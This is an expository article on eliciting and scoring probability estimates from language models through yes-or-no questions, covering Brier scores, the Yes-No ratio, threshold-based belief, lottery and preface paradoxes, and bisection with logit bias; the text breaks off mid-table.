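# Eliciting calibrated credences from language models with yes or no answers, before and after new evidence

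## Credences, calibration and the ways a model can answer yes or no

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them factual questions. A doctor, or a program that decides which claims go to a human checker, often needs to know both the answer and how probable it is that the answer is right. Eliciting a credence from a model means getting such a probability from it, and one of the simplest ways to do this is to ask a question that the model can answer with yes or no.

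A user can ask a model in at least four ways about the claim that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper. The claim is true, and the difference is several hundred kilometres. The outputs here are invented.

| What the user asks or reads | Output |
|---|---|
| "Is the Danube longer than the Dnieper? Answer yes or no." | yes |
| "Is the probability that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper above 80%? Answer yes or no." | no |
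| "How probable is it, from 0 to 100, that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper?" | 85 |
| The model's probabilities for the first word of its reply to the plain question | "yes" 0.63, "no" 0.27, anything else 0.10 |

The yes and the no are compatible, since someone 70% sure of the claim would give both answers. The written 85 is inconsistent with the no. The most natural reading of the last row is 70%, which fits the yes and the no but not the 85.

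The four can differ for several reasons. The plain question and the 80% question differ in content, so different answers to them need no further explanation. The model produces the written number token by token, like any other text, and nothing in that process forces the number to match the probabilities behind the word "yes". Each prompt is also a different input. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, stress that the token probability of an answer depends on the text that precedes it, so the model computes the probability of "yes" separately for each wording. A one-word reply also does not show how probable the answer was. A model will usually print "yes" whether it gives that word a probability of 0.55 or 0.99.

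### Degrees of belief and how to score them

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident in a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. Philosophers have often linked credences to betting. If your credence in a claim is 0.8, it is acceptable to pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. The link is loose, because a person who hates gambling may refuse the ticket however sure they are. The simplest way to get from a credence to a yes is the threshold rule, under which one says yes exactly when the credence is at least some value t.

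A credence is different from a belief about a probability. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes believing with 99% credence that Paris is in France from believing that the chance of Paris being in France is 99%. Similarly, someone can be certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so have a credence of 1 in that claim but 0.5 in heads. Unlike the second and third prompts in the table, the plain question doesn't mention a probability, so any degree of belief has to show in how strongly the model leans towards "yes". Whether models have credences in the sense that people do is disputed. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) finds it plausible but unproven that they do. One can score the probabilities that a model yields without settling this question.

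Calibration is the match between probabilities and frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the claims she gives a probability of 70% are true, about 20% of the claims she gives 20% are true, and so on. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so it cannot be checked on a single one. In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of answers that are right. Philosophers use it to mean how close a credence is to the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Here, accuracy means the share of right answers, and a scoring rule measures closeness to the truth value.

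The best-known such rule is the Brier score. For one forecast it is the squared distance between the probability and the truth value:

Brier score = (p − v)², where v is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

A forecast of 0.7 for the Danube claim scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, because the claim is true. If the claim were false, the same forecast would score 0.49. Lower scores are better, and one usually averages them over many claims. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the chance level for questions with two possible answers.

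The Brier score, for which lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her actual credence. If her credence is c and she reports q, her expected score is c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q², which equals c(1 − c) + (q − c)². Only the second term depends on her report, and it is zero when q equals c. With a credence of 0.7, she expects 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.25 if she reports 0.9, and 0.30 if she reports 1. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between q and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), she would expect 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so she would do best to exaggerate. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, had such incentives in mind when he proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), where he complained that verification schemes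 tempted forecasters to hedge or play the system instead of forecasting what they thought would occur.

Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful, as Brier's example of ten rain forecasts shows. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated. She would have matched the base rate, which is the share of cases in which the event occurs. But her forecasts would not have helped anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a particular day, because they never changed. Her average score would have been 0.21, against about 0.10 for the forecasts Brier tabulated. Brier's paper gives these scores as 0.42 and 0.19 because his original formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the modern figure.

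Conversely, a forecaster's yes or no answers can all be right while her probabilities are poor. Suppose she gives 0.51 on the three wet days and 0.49 on the seven dry ones. If she answers yes above 0.5 and no below it, she is right all ten times. But her probabilities are badly calibrated, since it always rained when she gave 0.51 and never when she gave 0.49. Her Brier score of 0.24 is also worse than that of the colleague who gave 0.3 every day.

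### From token probabilities to a number

The last row of the table needs some unpacking. For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a score called a logit, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. As Keeling and Street set it out, the probability of token k with logit x_k is

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T),

where T is the temperature, a setting that the user can often choose. To write text, the system picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats the computation. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token. Under sampling it holds a lottery in which each token's chance of winning is its probability. With the invented numbers above and T = 1, greedy decoding gives "yes" every time, whereas sampling gives "yes" in about 63 runs out of 100 and "no" in about 27.

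Asking a model the same question a hundred times and counting the yes answers gives an estimate of probability that depends on the sampling settings. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the tokens' probabilities, and one above 1 narrows them. Two common variants of sampling also exclude less probable tokens. Top-k sampling admits only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling admits only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed p. With top-p at 0.6, a "yes" with a probability of 0.63 would fill the set alone, and all hundred answers would be yes. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded is the least arbitrary choice, because it reproduces the distribution that the model learned in training. They add that even with these settings, one would still have to explain why the share of yes answers should reflect a degree of belief.

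Where the token probabilities are open to view, there is no need to count. But the probability of "yes" on its own, 0.63, is too low a figure for the credence. Hofweber and colleagues give two reasons. The model might have agreed in other words, such as "yeah" or "indeed", and it might have replied with something that is neither agreement nor disagreement, for instance that it cannot address such questions. Their remedy, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection, is to add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, and divide by the combined probability of all the ways of assenting or dissenting. In practice one can keep just the two words, and the result is the Yes–No ratio:

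Yes–No ratio = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no")).

For the Danube claim this is 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, use a typical engineering version of this method. They instruct the model to answer exactly YES or NO, then rescale the probabilities of those two words at the first token of the reply. The instruction makes other replies rare, but it slightly changes the text on which the probabilities depend.

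The Yes–No ratio has some of the same weaknesses as the probabilities used to compute it. It changes with temperature, so logits that give 0.70 at T = 1 give about 0.84 at T = 0.5 and 0.60 at T = 2. It also doesn't show how much probability the two words had in total. If "yes" has 0.02 and "no" has 0.01, the ratio is 0.67, although the model was almost certain to reply with something else. Finally, the ratio is computed from probabilities about which word comes next in a text, whereas a credence concerns whether a claim is true, so one has to test how well the ratio measures credence.

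If a model writes out an argument before its verdict, the probability of "yes" is conditional on that argument. If the argument has already favored one answer, the final word may do little more than repeat it. Some models don't provide token probabilities, and one commercial model that Kraisingkorn and colleagues used didn't expose the temperature setting either. A user then has to work with the model's written yes, no, or stated probability (a probability written as a number). *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) lists advantages of asking for a number, including that it needs no access to the model's internals and lets the model reason first. The drawbacks it lists include that the number can vary from one sampled reply to the next.

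### The probability of a claim and the probability of being right

Much of the research on models concerns the probability that the model's own answer is correct, rather than the probability of a claim supplied by the user. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, introduced a standard way to measure it. The model first answers a question. The experimenter then shows it the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and records the probability the model assigns to (A), called P(True). This measure is similar to the Yes–No ratio, but applied to the claim "this answer is correct".

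For a yes or no question, it is easy to confuse the model's credence in the claim with the probability that its answer is correct. Suppose the user asks whether the Dnieper is longer than the Danube, and the model's credence in this is 0.3. It answers "no", and the probability that this answer is correct is 0.7, which should not be recorded as its credence in the claim. If the credence in the claim is c and the model gives the more probable answer, it is right with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is larger, so the probability is never below one half. When a question has many possible answers, even the most probable one can have a probability below one half. For example, a model asked what year the Chain Bridge in Budapest opened may reply "1849" because no other year is more probable, yet give that answer a probability of only 0.4. If then asked whether 1849 was correct, it could answer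 "no" without contradicting itself.

P(True) is about the world, even though the model supplied the answer, because facts outside the model determine whether 1849 is right. Kadavath and colleagues contrast it with P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, estimated before any particular answer is proposed. P(IK) is about the model, so its value may rightly differ between models. Mixing the two makes comparisons misleading, so Kim and Kang require that a stated probability, the token probability it is compared with, and the label for right or wrong all refer to the same answer to the same question.

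### What new evidence should do to a credence

Conditioning is the standard account of how credences should change when new information arrives. The new credence in a claim is the earlier credence in it given the evidence. Suppose the credence in the Danube claim is 0.7, and the model then receives a web page that ranks the Danube above the Dnieper. Suppose also that such a page would show this ranking with probability 0.9 if the Danube is longer and 0.15 if it is not. Before the page arrives, the credence that the Danube is longer and the page ranks it higher is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The credence that the Danube is shorter and the page wrongly ranks it higher is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. The evidence rules out every other possibility, so rescaling these two credences to sum to 1 gives a new credence in the Danube claim of 0.63 / 0.675, or about 0.93.

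Odds make the same calculation shorter. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 0.7 corresponds to odds of 7 to 3. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 0.9 / 0.15 = 6. Bayes' rule in its odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives along with several equivalents, is then

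odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Multiplying odds of 7 to 3 by the likelihood ratio of 6 gives 14 to 1, which is a probability of 14/15, again about 0.93. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), and conditioning adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to them, which in natural logarithms gives 0.85 + 1.79 = 2.64. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, from an online collection of mathematical explanations, recommends this form chiefly because it gives a better grasp of how strong a piece of evidence is. Evidence with this likelihood ratio adds 1.79 to the log-odds whatever the starting point, but it would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.86 and one of 0.95 only to 0.99.

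In the running example, the model's plain answer was yes before the web page and should still be yes after it, but its answer to the 80% question should switch from no to yes. Such a switch is evidence about an underlying probability only if yes or no answers reveal probabilities, which is the first of two questions. The second is whether those probabilities stay calibrated when new information arrives. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.7 to each of a thousand claims like the one about the Danube, and 700 of them are true. Pages of the kind described would support 630 of the true claims and 45 of the false ones. About 93% of the 675 claims with a supporting page would then be true. A model that stayed at 0.7 for those claims would be underconfident, and one that moved to 0.99 would be overconfident, even though both were perfectly calibrated before seeing the pages.

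## What yes or no answers reveal at a fixed threshold

Suppose a model follows the threshold rule and is asked, "Is the probability that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper above 80%?" A yes places its credence somewhere from 0.8 to 1, and a no places it below 0.8. In general, a yes at threshold t places the credence in the interval [t, 1], and a no places it in [0, t). A threshold bit is a single yes or no answer that shows which side of a chosen threshold a hidden probability lies on.

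The two answers are rarely equally informative. At t = 0.9, a yes places the credence in the top tenth of the scale, while a no places it anywhere in the other nine tenths. So a no doesn't mean that the model thinks the claim is false. To check whether it does, one can ask about the opposite claim. If the model also answers no to "Is the probability that the Danube is *not* longer above 80%?", its credence in the Danube claim lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

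Philosophers have studied the rule as an account of belief. Richard Foley named it the Lockean thesis because he found hints of it in John Locke's remarks on probability and degrees of assent. On the view he discussed, believing a claim is being confident enough of it, and it is rational to believe a claim exactly when it is rational to be that confident. James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens developed a logic of belief along these lines in 1999. Wheeler (2014) reports in *Character Matching and the Locke Pocket of Belief* that probabilists such as Richard Jeffrey object that the rule licenses throwing away good information. Someone who hears only a yes at a threshold of 80% can't tell a credence of 0.81 from one of 0.999, although the difference would matter a great deal to anyone offering odds of 50 to 1.

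Interpreting a model's yes or no answers requires a weaker assumption than Foley's thesis. We need only assume that the model answers yes when its credence is above some fixed threshold and no when it is below, whatever else belief may involve.

When a question doesn't include a threshold, a yes shows only that the model's credence is at or above some threshold the user doesn't know. That threshold may be about one half for "Is the Danube longer than the Dnieper?" and much higher for "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" Two models with a credence of 0.7 may give opposite answers because they apply different thresholds. If a model changes its answer when the user rewords the question, its threshold may have changed while its credence stayed the same.

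### Why a scored agent would follow the rule

A simple scoring scheme gives an agent a reason to answer by the rule. Suppose she earns 1 point for a yes to a true claim, loses t/(1 − t) points for a yes to a false one, and gets 0 for declining to answer. If her credence in the claim is c, the expected score of a yes is

c × 1 − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive when her credence c is above t, negative when c is below t, and zero when they are equal. So she does better by answering only if c is above t, and she can do either if c equals t.

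| Threshold t | Loss for a false yes | Expected score of a yes at credence 0.7 | At credence 0.8 | At credence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss from a wrong yes to the gain from a right one. If a wrong yes about whether a mushroom is edible is 50 times as bad as a right yes is good, one should say yes only when one's credence is above 50/51, or about 0.98. An experimenter can therefore state the penalty in the prompt instead of the threshold, though the model may not do the arithmetic.

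The scheme can also reward a no to a false claim on the same terms. A no then has a positive expected score when 1 − c exceeds t. At t = 0.75, the agent says yes above 0.75, says no below 0.25 and declines in between, so its reply shows which of three ranges contains its credence. At t = 0.5, the middle range disappears. Below 0.5, the scheme fails because an agent can gain points by saying yes to both a claim and its negation. At t = 0.4, for example, a wrong answer loses only 2/3 of a point, so the two answers together gain 1/3 of a point whichever is true.

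Unlike the Brier score, this scheme doesn't reward an agent for knowing how far her credence is from t. At t = 0.75, she gives the same answer whether her credence is 0.76 or 0.99, and gets the same points if the claim is true. A model that scores well at that threshold has shown that it can sort claims around 0.75, but we learn little about how it would sort them around 0.95.

### Thresholds from the value of truth

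An examiner's points are an external incentive, but two philosophers have argued that the same arithmetic applies to someone who cares only about believing truths and avoiding falsehoods.

*Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran, 2015) describes a scholar who gains value R from each true belief and loses W from each false one. Her total is the sum over her beliefs, so claims she doesn't believe add nothing. Given any probability function, the set of beliefs with the highest expected total includes every claim whose probability is above W/(R + W) and none whose probability is below it. With R = 1 and W = t/(1 − t), that threshold is t.

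Easwaran compares how whole sets of beliefs score in each way the world might turn out, without assuming that the scholar has credences. One set dominates another if it never scores lower and sometimes scores higher, and a rational person must not hold a dominated set. Easwaran then proves that a set is undominated if it contains exactly the propositions whose probability is above a threshold, under some probability function that gives every possibility a probability above zero. This holds because a dominating set would have a higher expected score under that function, but the original set already has the highest one available.

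Some familiar rules of logic follow from this without further assumptions. Someone who believes both a claim and its opposite is certain to score R − W on the pair, which is a loss if W is greater than R. Someone who believes that the Danube is longer than 2,800 km, but not that it is longer than 2,700 km, would do better to replace the first belief with the second. The swap makes no difference if the river is longer than 2,800 km or shorter than 2,700 km, and it replaces a false belief with a true one if the length is in between. So a model that says yes to the stronger claim and no to the weaker one at the same threshold has made a mistake, whatever its credences are.

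For Easwaran, the probability function is only a convenient summary of the scholar's beliefs. If no claim sits exactly at the threshold, infinitely many functions fit the same beliefs, but their range can become narrow when there are many beliefs in a complicated pattern. Anyone who has only a model's yes and no answers is in much the same position, even if they think a real credence lies behind the answers.

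Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, uses nearly the same mathematics and credits Easwaran with proving the central theorem first, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. He starts from an agent who has credences and asks which beliefs she should expect to be most accurate. A true belief has a positive accuracy T, a false one has a negative accuracy F, and suspending judgment has accuracy 0. She should then believe whatever is more probable than −F/(T − F). With T = 1 and F = −2, the threshold is 2/3. Dorst concludes that belief is just sufficient confidence, because a rational agent's credences and values determine her beliefs.

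The argument depends heavily on an assumption that Dorst calls Accuracy First: only accuracy determines what to believe, so the theorist may not require in advance that beliefs be consistent or closed under deduction. Earlier philosophers, including Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher, also asked what to believe given the value of truth. They imposed deductive closure from the start, and Dorst holds that this is the only reason they didn't arrive at a threshold. A critic who thinks consistency is a requirement in its own right can accept all of the algebra but will reject this assumption, and therefore the argument. The assumption that the values of beliefs add up matters less. Dorst shows that each claim still has its own threshold when the value of a belief depends on the agent's other beliefs, as long as the order in which she considers the claims doesn't affect what she may rationally believe.

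The blog post *How inaccurate is your total doxastic state?* (2014) shows that when credences and beliefs are scored together, an incoherent agent may have no alternative that obeys the threshold rule and is certain to do better overall. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.5 in its opposite, which is incoherent because the two should sum to 1. Under the Brier score she would do slightly better with 0.55 and 0.45, whichever claim is true. But suppose she also gains 0.4 for a true belief and loses 0.6 for a false one, so that her threshold is 0.6. Moving to 0.55 puts the claim below the threshold, so she must give up her belief in it. If the claim is true, she forgoes 0.4 for an improvement of 0.005 in her Brier score. Dorst replies that one should first argue for coherent credences while holding the beliefs fixed, and apply the threshold only afterwards. This is a reasonable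 defense of the rule, but it suggests caution about adding a model's score for its stated probabilities to its score for yes or no answers, because the sum may no longer favor coherent numbers in every case.

### How a question moves the threshold

Dorst thinks a single threshold for all beliefs is too strong a conclusion, and he takes his examples from how people ordinarily talk about what they think. Before three tosses of a fair coin, most people would say they think it will land heads at least once, which has a probability of 0.875. But if they were told that a study puts the probability of a new fundamental particle at 0.9, they would not say they think it exists. When three horses have probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 of winning, people readily say they think the first will win.

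In his most detailed example, a man named Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, so the credence that he will win is 0.48 however the other tickets are distributed. If 520 other people have one ticket each, the natural answer to "Who do you think will win?" is Steve. If a single rival holds the other 520 tickets, the natural answer is the rival. But even in the first case, the natural answer to "Do you think Steve will win or lose?" is that he will lose.

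Dorst's explanation is that a question changes the penalty for error. "Who do you think will win?" presupposes an answer, so it lowers the penalty for naming the wrong person. With a reward of T = 1, if that penalty falls from 2 to 0.923, the threshold falls from 2/3 to just under 0.48, and the claim that Steve will win passes. For the claim that someone with 5 tickets will beat 995 single-ticket holders to pass, the penalty would have to fall to about 1/199 of the reward. In that case, people say they have no idea, unless the questioner makes clear that she only wants their best guess. To keep anyone from believing both that Steve will win and that he will lose, Dorst requires the threshold for a claim's opposite to rise whenever the threshold for the claim falls below one half.

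The same variation could affect a model's plain answers, since a model learns from text in which people talk this way. A partial remedy is to measure the threshold with claims whose probability is known. In a fair lottery of n tickets with one winner, each ticket has a probability of 1 − 1/n of losing. If a model answers yes to "Will ticket 7 lose?" for 100 tickets and no for 10, and its credences match the chances, its threshold for this question lies above 0.90 and at or below 0.99. But Dorst's cases suggest that this range may not apply to a question about rivers.

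### Yes answers that cannot all be true

Anyone who collects many yes answers at one threshold will eventually have a set that can't all be true. Two old puzzles about belief show why this doesn't always mean the model has contradicted itself.

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox concerns a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. At a threshold of 0.99, the claim that ticket 1 will lose gets a yes, because its probability is 0.999, and so does the same claim about every other ticket. The claim that some ticket will win also gets a yes, since it is certain. These 1,001 answers can't all be right, even though they come from coherent credences. At this threshold a true yes earns 1 point and a false yes loses 99. Exactly one of the answers will be false, so an agent who gives them all scores 1,000 − 99 = 901 points whichever ticket wins. An agent who declines to answer about the individual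 tickets avoids every error but scores only 1 point.

In the lottery, accepting several claims separately does not guarantee accepting them jointly. The answer is yes to the claim that the first ten tickets will all lose, which has a probability of 0.99, but no to the same claim about the first eleven, which has a probability of 0.989. Kyburg accepted this result and gave up the principle that whoever accepts two claims must accept their conjunction. Others keep that principle and deny that a high probability is enough for acceptance.

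David Makinson's preface paradox is similar, except that the claims could all be true until their author adds one more. She has checked every claim in her book, but she knows that earlier books on the subject all contained mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers surely does too. Either a claim in the book or the one in the preface must then be false. Suppose the book makes 500 claims, and she has a credence of 0.99 in each and treats them as independent. Her credence that all 500 are true is 0.99^500, or about 0.007, so her credence that the book contains an error is about 0.993. At a threshold of 0.99, she says yes to every claim in the book and yes to the claim that it contains an error. These figures depend on independence. Easwaran points out that when 100 claims each have a credence of 0.99, the credence that all of them are true can be anything up to 0.99 without violating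 the laws of probability.

If a model answers yes to 500 factual questions and then yes to "Is at least one of those answers wrong?", it may still be reporting its credences correctly. Pressing it to remove the inconsistency could make its answers less accurate.

### A test for incoherence

Yes answers that can't all be true do count as evidence of incoherent credences when the claims are few and the threshold is high. Suppose that n claims can't all be true. Then at most n − 1 of them are true however the world turns out, so the expected number of true ones is also at most n − 1. The expected number of true claims is the sum of their probabilities. Their average is therefore at most (n − 1)/n, and since they can't all be above the average, at least one of the claims has a credence of at most

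1 − 1/n.

If an agent says yes to all n claims at a threshold above this bound, her credences can't be coherent. The bound is 0.5 for two claims, about 0.67 for three, 0.8 for five and 0.999 for a thousand. The lottery has 1,001 claims, so its bound is just above 0.999. The threshold of 0.99 is below that, so those answers didn't show that the credences were incoherent.

Rivers provide a convenient set of three claims. Suppose a model says yes to each of these:

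- The Danube is longer than the Dnieper.
- The Dnieper is longer than the Don.
- The Don is longer than the Danube.

Suppose a model answers yes to questions about three claims: the Danube is longer than the Dnieper, the Dnieper is longer than the Don, and the Don is longer than the Danube. Any two of these claims could be true together, but all three would make the Danube longer than itself. If the questions asked whether each claim's probability was above 70%, the three yes answers prove incoherence, because at least one coherent credence must be 2/3 or lower. If they asked about 60%, the same answers don't prove incoherence. The model could hold the odd but coherent view that each of three orderings, from longest to shortest, has a probability of 1/3: Danube, Dnieper, Don; Dnieper, Don, Danube; and Don, Danube, Dnieper. Each claim holds in two of those orderings, so each has a credence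 of 2/3 and gets a yes at 60%.

The scoring gives the same bound. At t = 0.7 a false yes loses 7/3 points, so an agent who says yes to all three claims gets at best 2 − 7/3, a loss of at least a third of a point in every possible case. She would do better to decline all three. At t = 0.6 a false yes loses 1.5 points, so with two claims true and one false she would gain half a point. Easwaran uses a case of this kind, with three equally probable possibilities, to show that an inconsistent set of beliefs can be certain to score higher than a more cautious consistent set.

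Answers that pass the test still carry more information together than separately. A single yes at 60% shows only that the credence is between 0.6 and 1. Three yes answers about the rivers limit each credence to between 0.6 and 0.8, because the three can sum to at most 2 and the other two sum to at least 1.2. The thresholds can also differ. If the questions used 90%, 60% and 60%, three yes answers would again be incoherent, because the credences would have to sum to at least 2.1.

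A corresponding test applies to "no" answers. If at least one of n claims must be true, their probabilities sum to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/n or more. For example, one of the Danube, the Dnieper and the Don must be the longest of the three, so a model is incoherent if it denies for each river that the probability is above 30%. Three "no" answers at a 50% threshold would be coherent.

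A model can fail either test because its credences are incoherent or because it isn't applying the stated threshold, and the answers alone don't show which. Nor does a failure show which credences should change. Passing is only weak evidence of calibration, since coherent credences can still be badly calibrated.

### Whether high probability is enough for belief

Most opponents of the threshold rule think that no probability short of certainty is high enough for belief. Many philosophers hold that even if the odds against your lottery ticket are 1,000 to 1, you should believe only that it is very likely to lose, not that it will lose. Some argue, for example, that belief requires more than statistical evidence, and others that believing something means ruling out its opposite and relying on it as a premise in reasoning.

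Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, goes further and argues that a person can rationally have a credence of 1 in a claim without believing it. He gives two arguments, one of which he credits to Timothy Williamson. If either works, no threshold is high enough to guarantee belief.

Dorst replies first that it sounds wrong to say "The dog is probably outside, but I don't think she is." A person who sees a 70% chance of rain will say she thinks it will rain, and a professor who knows only that 90% of students get good grades will tell a student that she thinks he'll manage. He also argues that "think" and "believe" express the same state, since it sounds just as wrong to affirm one and deny the other. So on his account, belief in the everyday sense is a best guess, and merely statistical evidence can support it. Dorst agrees that some attitude must be consistent, support assertion and serve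 as a premise, but he says this attitude is being sure, which he identifies with a credence of 1. Weatherson's arguments raise a problem for this move, because a claim with probability 1 can still be false when there are infinitely many possibilities. For example, a point picked at random on a line has probability 0 of being any particular point, yet some point gets picked. Dorst's formal model has only finitely many possibilities, so the problem doesn't arise there in this form.

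The dispute over whether high probability is enough for belief matters only for some prompts. Someone who denies that it is enough can still answer yes to "Is the probability that ticket 7 will lose above 99%?", because the question is about a probability. "Will ticket 7 lose?" may call for an assertion, and a model that has learned to assert only what it could claim to know might refuse to say yes even at a credence of 0.999. The refusal would then reflect a norm about assertion, and a user who took it to mean a credence below one half would be badly wrong. Stating the threshold in the question removes this ambiguity but relies on the model to apply the number.

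### Greedy and sampled answers

The decoding method also affects the threshold behind a plain yes. Under greedy decoding, the model prints "yes" when its Yes–No ratio is above one half, unless a third reply is more probable. If the ratio equals the credence, the plain question has a threshold of 0.5. But if training has made the model less likely to say yes, its ratio might be only 0.3 for a claim in which its credence is 0.7. It would then print "no", so its threshold would be above 0.7.

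When the answer is sampled, a single yes or no doesn't show which side of the threshold the ratio is on, because the model would sometimes say yes even to a claim with a ratio of 0.1. Sampling also lowers the expected score. If the ratio equals the credence, and a right answer gains 1 point while a wrong one loses 1, then always saying yes at a credence of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.4, while sampling the answer has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = 0.16.

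Sampling also weakens the test with the three rivers. Suppose that at a threshold of 70% a model is very likely to answer yes to two of the claims and, correctly, more likely to answer no to the third, with a Yes–No ratio of 0.2. In about one run in five it will answer yes to all three, and an experimenter who saw only that run would wrongly report that the model's credences are incoherent. She can avoid this error by using greedy decoding, or by repeating each question and taking the more frequent answer.

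## Recovering a probability by varying the threshold

If a model follows the threshold rule without error, answering yes at a 50% threshold and no at a 90% threshold places its credence between 0.5 and 0.9. Further questions about the same claim narrow the range. Bisection, which sets each new threshold at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrows it fastest.

| Threshold | Answer | Range that remains |
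|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | yes | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | no | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 0.8125 | yes | 0.8125 to 0.875 |

Each answer halves the range, so k consistent answers locate the credence within an interval of width 1/2^k. After four answers the width is 1/16, and the midpoint, about 0.844, is within 1/32 of the credence. After seven answers the width is below 0.01. No other series of k yes or no questions can guarantee a narrower interval, because k answers can form only 2^k patterns.

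### Wrong answers

Bisection cannot recover from a wrong answer. If the model wrongly says no at 0.75, the search moves to the range from 0.5 to 0.75. The model then correctly says yes at 0.625, 0.6875 and every later threshold, so the estimate approaches 0.75 but never passes it. A run of identical answers may therefore mean that an earlier answer was wrong. A credence of 0.749 would produce the same run, so the experimenter has to ask again at 0.75 to distinguish the two cases.

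If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a search with four questions contains at least one error 34% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to 2.8% per threshold and 11% for the whole search, but takes twelve queries. Repetition only helps with errors that vary from run to run. Under greedy decoding the same prompt should give the same answer every time, so the experimenter has to reword the question instead.

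Errors are also more likely when the threshold is close to the credence. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, describe noisy answers with a curve:

log-odds of a yes = α + β × (log-odds of the credence − log-odds of the threshold).

Here β measures how sharply the model switches from yes to no, and α measures its general tendency to say yes. With invented values of α = 0 and β = 3, a model with a credence of 0.83 says yes 99% of the time at a threshold of 0.5, 81% at 0.75, 59% at 0.8125 and 25% at 0.875. It gives all four answers in the table in only about 35% of searches. Many of the errors are small, though. A wrong no at 0.8125 leaves a range that misses the credence by less than 0.02, while a wrong no at 0.5 leaves one that misses it by at least 0.33.

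A safer design asks about every threshold in a fixed set, such as 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A credence of 0.83 gives eight yes answers, which puts the switch from yes to no between 0.75 and 0.85. One wrong answer changes the count by one and moves the estimate by 0.1, wherever it occurs. The error may also be easy to spot, such as a no at 0.35 between yes answers at 0.25 and 0.45. If all ten questions share a conversation, the model may repeat its last answer as the thresholds rise, so the experimenter should put them in random order. Asking each question in a separate conversation removes this influence altogether.

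The switching point may differ from the credence even when it is measured perfectly. If α is −0.6 in the example above, the model switches at 0.80 instead of 0.83, and testing more thresholds on that claim cannot distinguish a lower credence from a bias against answering yes. Smolin and Wilder deal with this by fitting the curve to 500 cases at a time and tying its scale to the probabilities that the model states. This helps only to the extent that the stated probabilities measure belief well.

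### Three ways to pose the threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold is to write it in the prompt, as in the 80% question about the Danube and the Dnieper. The answer then depends on both the model's credence and its ability to compare that credence with a number, and a model may get the comparison wrong.

An experimenter can also offer a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 if the Danube is longer, and the other, a reference lottery, pays $100 with a known probability of 80%. Someone who wants the money should bet on the Danube if her credence that it is longer is above 0.8. The experimenter can vary the lottery's probability until she switches, and the probability at which she switches describes how she chooses.

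The third approach keeps the question fixed and adds a bias to the token "yes" when the system picks the reply. This measures the Yes–No ratio without requiring the model to interpret a threshold.

### Adding a bias to the "yes" token

Some companies hide token probabilities but let users add a constant to the logit of any token. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn this setting into a threshold question.

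Let z_yes and z_no be the logits of the two words. When we keep only these two words, the log-odds of "yes" are simply the difference between the logits:

Yes–No ratio ≥ t exactly when z_yes − z_no ≥ log(t / (1 − t)).

The user subtracts log(t / (1 − t)) from the logit of "yes". Greedy decoding then compares z_yes − log(t / (1 − t)) with z_no and prints whichever word has the higher score. It prints "yes" exactly when the Yes–No ratio is at least t, counting a tie as a yes. For a ratio of 0.83, the logit of "yes" starts 1.59 above that of "no", and the earlier search becomes:

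| Threshold t | Subtracted from "yes" | Remaining lead of "yes" | Reply |
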